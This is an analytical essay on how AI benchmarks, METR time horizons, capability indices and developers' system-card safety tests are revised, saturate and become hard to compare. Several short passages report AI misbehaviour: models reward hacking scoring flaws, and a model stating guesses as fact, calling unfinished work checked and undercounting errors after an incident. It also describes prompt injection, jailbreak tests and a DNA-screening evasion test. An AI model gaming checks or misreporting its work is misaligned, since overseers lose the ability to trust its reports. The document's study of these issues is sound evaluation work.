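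Results on Verified since February give some reason to keep running a flawed test. Scores had seemed to stall at about 81%, and OpenAI's audit offered a plausible reason, but within four months Anthropic reported 95.5%. If every developer had followed OpenAI's advice and dropped the test, nobody would have learned that scores could rise so far, or had reason to ask how. Replacement tests can fail too, and OpenAI's endorsement of Pro lasted less than five months. Switching tests also permanently rules out comparisons with older models that developers have withdrawn, because nobody can run them on the new test. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, Epoch staff make a more general point by asking listeners to imagine having no benchmarks at all.

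Much of this disagreement goes away if developers stop using a flawed test as a headline result and independent testers keep running it with a clear label, as Epoch does with Verified. Anyone with a list of the faulty tasks in a coding benchmark and a model's result on each task can also preserve part of the old series by recalculating the model's score without running it again. Suppose a model passed 400 of the 500 tasks in Verified, including 31 of the 82 faulty ones. Its score is 80% on the full set and 369 out of 418, or 88%, on the rest. The recalculated score would still include any benefit from contamination, and it would reflect OpenAI's decision to audit only tasks that gave o3 trouble. To link the old series to one on new tasks, testers need to run several models on both tests before they drop the old one.

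## Capability trends whose past values are recalculated

Claims about how fast AI is improving often rest on a chart that puts models from several years on one scale. The people who maintain such a series have to keep adding harder tasks and repairing faulty ones so that it can still measure new models. Each change can alter the values of old models as well as new ones, which changes the apparent rate of progress. The best-known series is METR's time horizon. Two others, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, each combine many benchmarks into a single number.

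### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed measuring models in units of human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone, and a model usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

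Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can grade them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker that METR updates with new results, METR pays experienced professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly relies on expert estimates. Each model then attempts each task several times. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives the logistic curve that it fits to each model's results. With logarithms to base 2, it is

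P(success) = σ(*β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* is a slope that sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original tasks. These two figures determine *β*, the slope of the logistic curve. The log-odds of success, *x*, are 0 at the 50% horizon and ln 4, or about 1.39, at the 80% horizon. The longer horizon is 10.7 times the shorter one, or 3.42 doublings, so *β* is 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling of task length. Each doubling therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third, and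 the model should still succeed 40% of the time on tasks of 9 hours 38 minutes.

The curve for Opus 4.5 is shallow. A model with the same 50% horizon and a slope of 0.8 would have an 80% horizon of 87 minutes. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was the longest METR had recorded at the time, but its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models, so someone who needs reliable work would have seen little progress.

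### Two revisions in three months

In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) replaced the original set of 170 tasks with one of 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the description or human completion time of 53 others. Most of the removed or changed tasks were confusing, had scoring errors, or let a model get credit without doing the work. METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, a widely used framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

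These are the 50% horizons, in minutes, for some of the models that METR measured on both sets:

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

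Nearly all the new values fall within the margins of error of the old ones, so the revision looks minor for any single model. But it steepened the trend, because old models moved down and recent ones moved up. About 29 months passed between the first version of GPT-4 and GPT-5. On the original suite, the horizon grew 26-fold over that time, doubling every 188 days. For the same two models, the new suite shows 61-fold growth, a doubling every 148 days.

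METR attributes most of the change to the tasks and to random variation between runs. To check the effect of the software separately, it ran five models on the original tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes in Vivaria and 270 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 122 in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, which suggests that their scores depended somewhat on the prompts and tools they were given.

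The second revision, on 3 March, corrected a statistical mistake. METR's fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep slopes (regularization) that was strong enough to make every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, which passes most of the tasks in the suite, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon comes out too long. The same penalty tends to make a weak model's horizon too short, so the mistake exaggerated growth at both ends. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A full 20% cut would lower Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes to 256, below its value on the original suite.

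### The doubling time depends on the window

METR summarises the whole series as the number of days the horizon takes to double. That number depends on which models are included in the fit. The table gives METR's January figures, before the March correction. The last column converts the doubling time on the newer suite into growth per year.

| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year |
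|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Extending the longest trend by one year from a horizon of 320 minutes gives about 19 hours, while extending the trend since 2024 gives about 92 hours. Both forecasts use METR's data.

The figure for the longest window hardly changed between versions, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because both fits use the same old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR did not rerun these models on the new tasks because doing so would have required major changes to the software. The short windows contain few models, and METR measures the newest of these least precisely.

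Quoting a doubling time without the period it covers causes confusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's original plot as showing a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, and four months is closer to the later estimate for models since 2023.

Some evidence from outside METR's data suggests that progress did speed up. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. It found none on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test without external tools, but it had only about a year of early data there and could have missed one. Forecasters therefore have a reason to prefer the shorter window, at least for programming, though the case is weaker for work that is hard to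 check.

Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. If METR had overestimated the human time for every task by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

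ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest. Strong models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true doubling time would be shorter.

A doubling of the time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

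METR measured the fastest growth while models were crossing that easy stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, both lie above it, with horizons of 60 and 320 minutes. Between them, the horizon doubled about every 113 days, compared with 89 days for the full period since 2024. Two models are too few to be conclusive, but the slower growth is in the direction Fithian's result predicts.

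### At the edge of the task suite

To measure a model's horizon well, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it has few of them. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR timed people on only five of these and estimated the rest. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR already called the expanded suite nearly saturated in a February progress report (METR, 2026). When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

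Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of a model near this limit. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out that this was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but that the interval is too wide to tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

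METR's March analysis also tried other reasonable methods on Opus 4.6. The entry for a shared slope is calculated from METR's noise-adjusted figure.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's estimate after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Using the same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusting for noise in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
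| Leaving out the public tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Leaving out the public tasks and adjusting for noise | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, the model's 50% horizon gets shorter even though the model does better on short tasks. If a strong model fails a few very easy tasks, the fitted curve can only account for those failures with a shallow slope, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without the failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter length. The model's 80% horizon, however, almost doubles, to more than two hours.

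Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on five of the public tasks, which come from a set called RE-Bench and involve optimising machine-learning code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects that the model is just good at this kind of work. If so, the 12-hour figure is legitimate, but it depends a good deal on these five tasks.

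Noise in the human times pushes in the same direction. METR believes that 80% of its estimates for untimed tasks are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are disproportionately overestimates, so a model that passes those tasks gets too long a horizon. METR's adjustment for this is rough, because it adds extra noise, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise.

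The shared slope deserves more weight than the other alternatives because it gave the best predictions when METR withheld a family of similar tasks and used each method to predict a model's results on them. All of these figures fall inside METR's published interval, so they don't contradict its estimate. But most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models, which is a reason to treat the central figure as somewhat high. The main reason to think it is too low is ErnestScribbler's point about failed human attempts.

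How METR treats cheating can matter even more than the curve. Models sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring to pass without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for suspicious runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review each flagged run before METR settles its score. Such a run could be counted as a failure, counted as a success, or left out. Depending on this choice, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The two higher estimates are well beyond the length of the longest task in the suite, so they depend on the assumed shape of the curve in a range where METR has no results.

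In January, before these results, one of the original paper's main authors warned in a piece for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

METR published a larger revision on 20 November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, relaying a report by *MIT Technology Review*, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

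Longer tasks should give a firmer upper bound on the horizons of strong models. They also change the mix of tasks in the series, as the January revision did, so a horizon from the new set needs its own label even if it is still expressed in hours.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR runs its own tasks, while Epoch AI's index pools results from many benchmarks. Hardly any model has taken all of them, and a benchmark that separates weak models is usually too easy to separate strong ones. Epoch deals with this through item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. It fits all the results together, giving each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

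expected score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch can compare two models that have no benchmark in common because results from models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model with 160 points is not twice as capable as one with 80.

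Epoch estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, so new results can change old scores. Suppose an old model has been tested on only one benchmark and scored 50%, so that its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If results from newer models lead Epoch to raise that difficulty by two points, the old model's capability score also rises by two points without being retested. Correcting a benchmark, as Epoch did with FrontierMath, can also change old scores.

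These shifts are usually small compared with the gaps between generations, but they can be as large as the gaps between rival models. Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra 167 points on a page published in September 2026. Jaeho Lee of Epoch gives it 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Lee calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. If Epoch added enough coding benchmarks to the overall index, Fable 5.1 could take the lead without either model changing.

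The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as a thermometer does. This applies to Epoch's index because its points come from a chosen formula. A different formula could fit the same test results about as well but stretch one part of the scale, making progress there look faster. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking models than for showing that one gain was twice as large as another.

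Forecasters sometimes convert index points into time horizons, which combines the uncertainties of both series. The technology writer Ramez Naam describes a rule of thumb in which five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, a one-point revision changes the estimated horizon by about 15%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites an estimate, based on Anthropic's own version of the index, that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. No task in Time Horizon 1.1 was that long, so the estimate extends the rule beyond the data that supports it.

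METR has used Anthropic's index differently, to compare the company's models with its earlier ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This comparison doesn't require converting scores into hours, but it still relies on a point meaning the same thing before and after October 2025.

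A high position on the index does not guarantee professional-quality work, either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that led Epoch's index, on tasks from Epoch's offices. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Artificial Analysis and its version numbers

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler, because it averages a model's scores on a fixed list of tests. The average is easy to understand but sensitive to which tests are on the list. If one model scores 80, 50 and 62 on three tests and a rival scores 70, 60 and 60, the first model leads by 64 to 63.3. If the index then replaces the third test with a harder one, and the models score 30 and 40 on it, their averages become 53.3 and 56.7. Both models appear to have got worse, and the rival is now ahead.

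Artificial Analysis numbers the versions of its ranking, which in 2026 included 4.1.1, 4.3 and 5. When it moved to version 4.3 in September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead at 53. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* later put Claude Fable 5.2 first with 65, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but gave no version. Fable 5.2 may be much better than Fable 5.1, or the tests may have changed, so the 12-point difference can be attributed to the model only if both scores come from the same version. A change of version can also easily break a tie or reverse a narrow lead. Scores need to be labeled with the effort level too, because the same model may appear in the ranking more than once with different settings.

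### Linking old and new values

In January METR ran some of its models on both suites. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half, so a single conversion factor would not have worked.

METR did not rerun Claude Opus 4.1, which had a time horizon of 114 minutes on the original suite. Models with similar horizons give the most relevant comparison. Claude Opus 4 rose 17%, from 86 to 101 minutes, and o3 rose 29%, which would put Opus 4.1 between 134 and 147 minutes on the new suite. GPT-5 started only slightly higher, at 138 minutes, and applying its percentage increase to Opus 4.1 would give 177 minutes. These estimates can fill a gap in a chart, but they are too imprecise to rank Opus 4.1 against models with similar horizons.

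METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its original series, partly because developers had withdrawn some of them. It tested an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks shortly before those models were withdrawn, but only in the old software. METR also skips some new releases, and its tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a horizon estimate. The highest point on the chart therefore shows the best model METR has measured, which may not be the best model of its time.

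Dates matter because old values remain in circulation after a revision, even on METR's own pages. The tracker has a change log and lets readers switch between the two versions of the series, but in August its FAQ still gave GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. That value comes from the original suite, and Time Horizon 1.1 had revised it to 3 hours 34 minutes in January. Anyone who compared the old figure with a newer model's score would overstate the progress between the two models.

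METR has also released its analysis code and the results for both versions. ErnestScribbler used them to recalculate the trend with different assumptions about the human times, and outsiders can do the same for the next correction without waiting for METR. But only about 15% of the tasks are public, so outsiders can refit the curves but cannot rerun most of the tasks or judge whether they are fair. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which is the one bias that might change the doubling time.

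## Developers' own safety tests, and what replaces them when they stop telling models apart

Benchmarks and capability indices mainly serve to compare models. Developers also run tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, and they publish the results in its system card. Some of these tests check for harmful output, such as hateful abuse or bad advice to someone in a mental health crisis. Others check for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or doing AI research without human help.

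Saturation affects the two kinds of test differently. If a model responds safely to 99.9% of harmful requests, its score is good, and the only loss is that nobody can tell whether the next model is better. On tests of dangerous capability, a low score is reassuring, because a developer can rule out the danger if its model fails tasks that any real attacker would have to manage. Once models pass those tasks, the test can neither rule out the danger nor prove that it is real, so the developer has to reach its conclusion some other way.

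### Hard cases from real use

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the models Sol, Terra and Luna, reports results on Production Benchmarks. OpenAI introduced these because its models had nearly saturated its older "Standard" tests of harmful output. The new tests use conversations that resemble difficult examples from real use, and the score is the share of responses that stay within OpenAI's policies. OpenAI runs them on the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards used in its products.

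OpenAI chose cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, so the error rates don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. This choice can also make newer models look safer than older ones when they aren't. If two models each give a harmful answer in 1 of every 100 conversations, but not in the same ones, a test made up only of the first model's failures would give that model 0% and the second close to 100%, although they are equally safe. The real effect is smaller because models from one developer share many weaknesses, and OpenAI found that the GPT-5.6 models performed about as well as their predecessors in every category except gore. Still, a small gain on such a test is weak evidence that a new model is safer.

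The categories changed too. OpenAI merged "hate" and "harassment" because they overlapped, so no combination of the two old scores gives a proper baseline for the new one. It also renamed "violence" to "gore" without changing the test, so someone who looks only at the labels would think that one series had ended and another had begun.

The same card shows how quickly a safety test can stop telling models apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads through a tool. On OpenAI's test of known attacks, GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9%, GPT-5.2 97.1%, GPT-5.4 99.8% and GPT-5.5 100%. On a set of stronger attacks, GPT-5.4 resisted 69.7%, Sol 91.0% and the cheaper Terra 94.6%. The first set can no longer rank these models, and the second probably won't be able to for much longer.

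### What a reader can compare between two cards

In each new system card, OpenAI uses recent snapshots of its older models as the baseline, so the GPT-5.5 in the GPT-5.6 tables may not be the GPT-5.5 that OpenAI tested at launch. This helps customers choose between the two models today, but it is less useful for tracing progress, because the snapshot, the data, the grader and the policy that defines a violation may all have changed since launch. OpenAI warns readers generally not to treat scores from outside the table as directly comparable.

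Comparisons within one table remain the most reliable. When a model appears in two cards, its scores can also show how much the measure has changed. If GPT-5.5 had scored 90% in its own card and 84% in the next, a six-point gap between two models from different cards would be little evidence of a real difference between them.

Scores from tests with similar names aren't always comparable. OpenAI's MLE-Bench Revised keeps the most informative machine-learning problems from the original MLE-Bench and replaces the rest, so scores on the two shouldn't be treated as one series. OpenAI also now plots many results as a curve over effort levels, and a single score from an older system card can only be compared with the point on that curve for the same effort level. OpenAI calls the results of its test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) "directional rather than definitive"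 because it is still changing the test.

### Why OpenAI prefers HealthBench Professional

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well a model handles conversations about health. Graders check each answer against a list of points that it should or should not contain. Longer answers have more chances to include the right points, so OpenAI corrects for length:

adjusted score = raw score − *c* × (*L* − 2000) / 500

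Here *L* is the average answer length in characters, and *c* is 2.99 for HealthBench and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, a newer test based on clinicians' work.

| Model | HealthBench, raw | HealthBench, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
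| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 60.5 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw HealthBench score of the eight models in OpenAI's table and the lowest length-adjusted score. Its answers averaged 4,222 characters, and the adjustment lowered its score by 13.3 points. Comparing a raw score from one document with an adjusted score from another can therefore show a change in performance that comes only from the adjustment.

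Sol is slightly behind GPT-5 on adjusted HealthBench but more than 14 points ahead on Professional. OpenAI says this is because HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for frontier models, the level above which differences in score come mostly from inconsistent grading. This level can be well below 100, so a test can stop being informative at 57 points. Another possibility is that the models haven't become much better at ordinary health conversations. OpenAI prefers the first explanation because gains on Professional have predicted gains on its other internal tests much better, but it has not published those results.

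Conveniently for OpenAI, Sol improved most on the test the company recommends, HealthBench Professional, where it gained 8.7 points over GPT-5.5 compared with 0.4 on HealthBench. But OpenAI published all the variants, including the unflattering ones. One of them, HealthBench Consensus, has indeed stopped separating the models, since all eight score between 94 and 97. Anthropic also included HealthBench Professional in its card for Claude Opus 4.8, so OpenAI is not the only developer using the newer test.

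### Harder tests of dangerous capability

OpenAI's safety framework has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. One test for High is a set of puzzles in which the model must break into a vulnerable program to find hidden text. Models had solved most of the original puzzles, so OpenAI assembled 63 new ones that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved even with a lot of computing power. Sol scored 96.7% on the new set, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

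Such a score supports a rating of High but can't rule out Critical. To test for Critical, OpenAI let Sol search for weaknesses in widely used, well-defended software over several days. Sol found credible leads but did not turn any into a complete working attack. OpenAI attributes this mainly to poor judgement about which leads deserved more effort. The test is much closer to real work than a puzzle is, but a failure is harder to interpret. Sol failed with this particular harness and budget, and a better harness might make up for some of the poor judgement.

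In the same card, OpenAI replaced its tests of how well models do AI research. Models were close to saturating one of the old tests, and another contained problems that could not be solved under the test conditions. In one of the new tests, models must find 41 real bugs that had taken up hours or days of OpenAI researchers' time. In another, they must speed up the training of a small language model, and they are scored on the fraction of the original training time they save. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means training 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI found that Sol and Terra did substantially better than GPT-5.5 but concluded that none of the three new models reached High for self-improvement.

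New tests tell models apart again, and OpenAI ran some older models on them for comparison. But outsiders cannot rerun these tests, because one uses bugs from OpenAI's private experiments and another uses OpenAI's own hardware.

### Anthropic's AI research tests

Anthropic's tasks follow the same idea, with thresholds that translate a score into hours of skilled human work. In its training-speed test, making a small language model train more than four times as fast counts as 4 to 8 hours of work. While testing Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) found a flaw in every earlier run of this test. The runs had used different types of processor, so scores depended partly on the machine. Anthropic then repeated the test on one fixed configuration.

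| Model | Speedup in its own card | Speedup in the June 2026 re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99× | 3.95× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53× | 16.45× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.09× | 30.75× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77× | 50.67× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.42× | 60.81× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 32.64× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | none | 69.61× |

The correction matters most for comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 would look 64% better against the old Mythos Preview figure, but it is 14% better on equal hardware. A reader who used the figure from the older card could have concluded that AI research capability was suddenly accelerating, the kind of change the test is meant to help detect.

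Opus 4.8 scored far below its predecessor, Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic, it usually made one round of improvements, judged the result good enough and stopped, although its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7. A low average can therefore reflect a lack of persistence rather than a lack of ability, which makes it weaker evidence for ruling out a danger.

Opus 4 was just below the four-fold mark, and Mythos 5 exceeded it 17 times over. As scores rose, Anthropic gave them less weight. In February 2026 it reported that Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the thresholds below which a test score could be conclusive. It therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. Some of them thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher with sufficiently powerful tools, but none thought it could with current or near-future ones. Sixteen people is a small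 sample, so even if they were chosen at random from the staff, they could plausibly all give the same answer while up to 17% of their colleagues disagreed.

In May, Anthropic omitted all the task results from the card for Opus 4.8. It published them again within two weeks in the card for Mythos 5, but only as a comparison with earlier models. Mythos 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but one of the tasks. On the remaining task, which involves writing a compiler, it passed 85.3% of the complex tests, below the 90% threshold.

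### What the conclusion rests on now

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is that AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which Anthropic assesses by looking for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI.

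When its safety tests stop telling models apart, Anthropic gives the most weight to its employees' experience of working with Mythos 5. It supports this with mistakes found in 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version. In 41 of these, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it was not. In one case, the model declared a software release healthy after checking for only one kind of error. When the release was found to have caused an incident, the model undercounted the errors by a factor of 20.

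These examples are concrete, and they describe faults that would get a human colleague into trouble. But Anthropic did not count how often its researchers make similar mistakes, so there is no human baseline for comparison. Trends between models are also hard to follow because Anthropic used Claude to search for Mythos 5's mistakes, while the examples for Opus 4.8 came from issues flagged by hand in about 5,600 sessions. Claude may have missed some mistakes by another Claude model, but that would make Mythos 5 look better than it is, so it does not undermine the conclusion that the model can't replace researchers.

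A model with many such faults could still speed up research a great deal, as Anthropic acknowledged for Opus 4.8. Anthropic tests for acceleration with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, calculated from internal results. In April, Mythos Preview jumped above the earlier trend line. If AI had begun to speed up its own development, each new model should be further above the line than the last. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, about as far above the line as Mythos Preview, so Anthropic interprets the jump as a one-off.

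This argument is sensible but rests on very little data. Mythos 5 scored only 2.4 points higher than the best snapshot of Mythos Preview, which scored 158.9, and the 95% interval for Mythos 5 runs from 157.3 to 165.4. With so much uncertainty and only one new model, a moderate acceleration could easily go unnoticed. METR has estimated how much growth in this index has sped up, and the interval for that estimate includes a doubling. But faster growth meets Anthropic's criterion only if AI caused it, and more computing power or staff could also raise the index.

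To identify AI's contribution, Anthropic relies on internal measures of productivity, most of which it keeps private for competitive reasons. It reports that AI speeds up its work meaningfully, mostly in engineering, but falls well short of doubling the overall pace. The two statements are compatible. If AI speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor *k* and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speedup is

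1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s* / *k*)

If engineering is half the work and AI makes it three times as fast, research as a whole goes only 1.5 times as fast. Even if engineering took no time at all, research would go only twice as fast. Outsiders can follow this reasoning, but they don't know what share of Anthropic's research work is engineering or how much AI speeds it up.

### Conclusions inherited from a stronger model

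Anthropic needed less evidence for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 because it had already judged that Mythos Preview, a more capable model overall, fell short of the threshold, and a weaker model presumably would too. Anthropic therefore ran no new staff survey for Opus 4.8. For biological and chemical weapons, it used only automated tests, without expert red-teaming (in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model) or trials with human participants.

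OpenAI used the same reasoning within one release. It tested Sol for Critical cyber capability, found that Sol did not have it, and concluded the same about Terra and Luna because both are smaller and did worse on simpler tests.

The shortcut saves expensive work, and it is sound if the first verdict was right and the ranking of the models holds for the skill in question. The ranking is the less certain of the two. Anthropic ranked Opus 4.8 below Mythos Preview on its index (155.5 to 158.3), using only 11 tests instead of the previous 25. A model with a lower average can also be better at a particular skill.

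Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos Preview twice in the automated biology tests. In one case, a test of whether a model could get around the screening of DNA orders, Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten targets and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic attributed the gap to a grading script that had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 later succeeded for only two of ten, which suggests that this score does not track general ability very well.

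In the other case, models ranked biological sequences by a measured property. Opus 4.8 did slightly better than Mythos Preview over the whole set, with a correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.77. Anthropic added an analysis of only the top 5% of sequences, where Mythos Preview was clearly better, and argued that only the best candidates matter in practice. That is plausible, but an explanation chosen after seeing the result deserves less trust than one fixed beforehand. Anthropic did keep the new measure for Mythos 5, which scored higher on it than any earlier model, so the measure has not always given reassuring results.

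A limit on a model's capability does not limit its risk, which also depends on who can use it. Opus 4.8 was available to the public, while Mythos Preview was not. Anthropic's alignment risk assessment accounted for this by examining two more ways Opus 4.8 could do harm, one inside other AI developers and one inside governments. Its July assessment of Opus 5 relied on Fable 5 in the same way.

### The judgement on novel weapons

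Mythos 5 was more capable than every earlier Claude model, so Anthropic could not rely on a comparison with a stronger model and had to assess it directly. The hardest decision concerned CB-2, the threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical and biological weapons.

The strongest sign that AI might help non-specialists match specialists came from a harmless exercise. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models and gave the teams 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Three teams had a specialist in plant disease, and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the general teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

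With only six teams, this result could be due to chance. If specialists had no advantage, the two best teams would both be general ones 20% of the time (3/6 × 2/5). Every team also had the model, so the exercise can't separate the model's contribution from the people's. The result is still evidence against the idea that specialists keep a large advantage when everyone uses Mythos 5, and a verdict of "not crossed" depends on that idea.

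However, experts found that the model rarely had new ideas and tended to overcomplicate its designs. It also carried out plans even when it had noticed flaws in them. In a trial with five teams, scrutiny revealed critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether any design would work. It also gave weight to its general experience that models do worse in real work than in well-defined tests. For these reasons, Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but called the decision much less clear than for previous models.

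Until shortly before the release of Opus 4.8, the CB-2 threshold covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams build weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anthropic then reworded the threshold and described the change as a clarification that would not have altered its past verdicts. But Anthropic also believes that Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams and materially raise their chances of success, which would have been much harder to reconcile with a verdict of "not crossed" under the old wording.

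### What a controlled trial adds

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work related to biological risk, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

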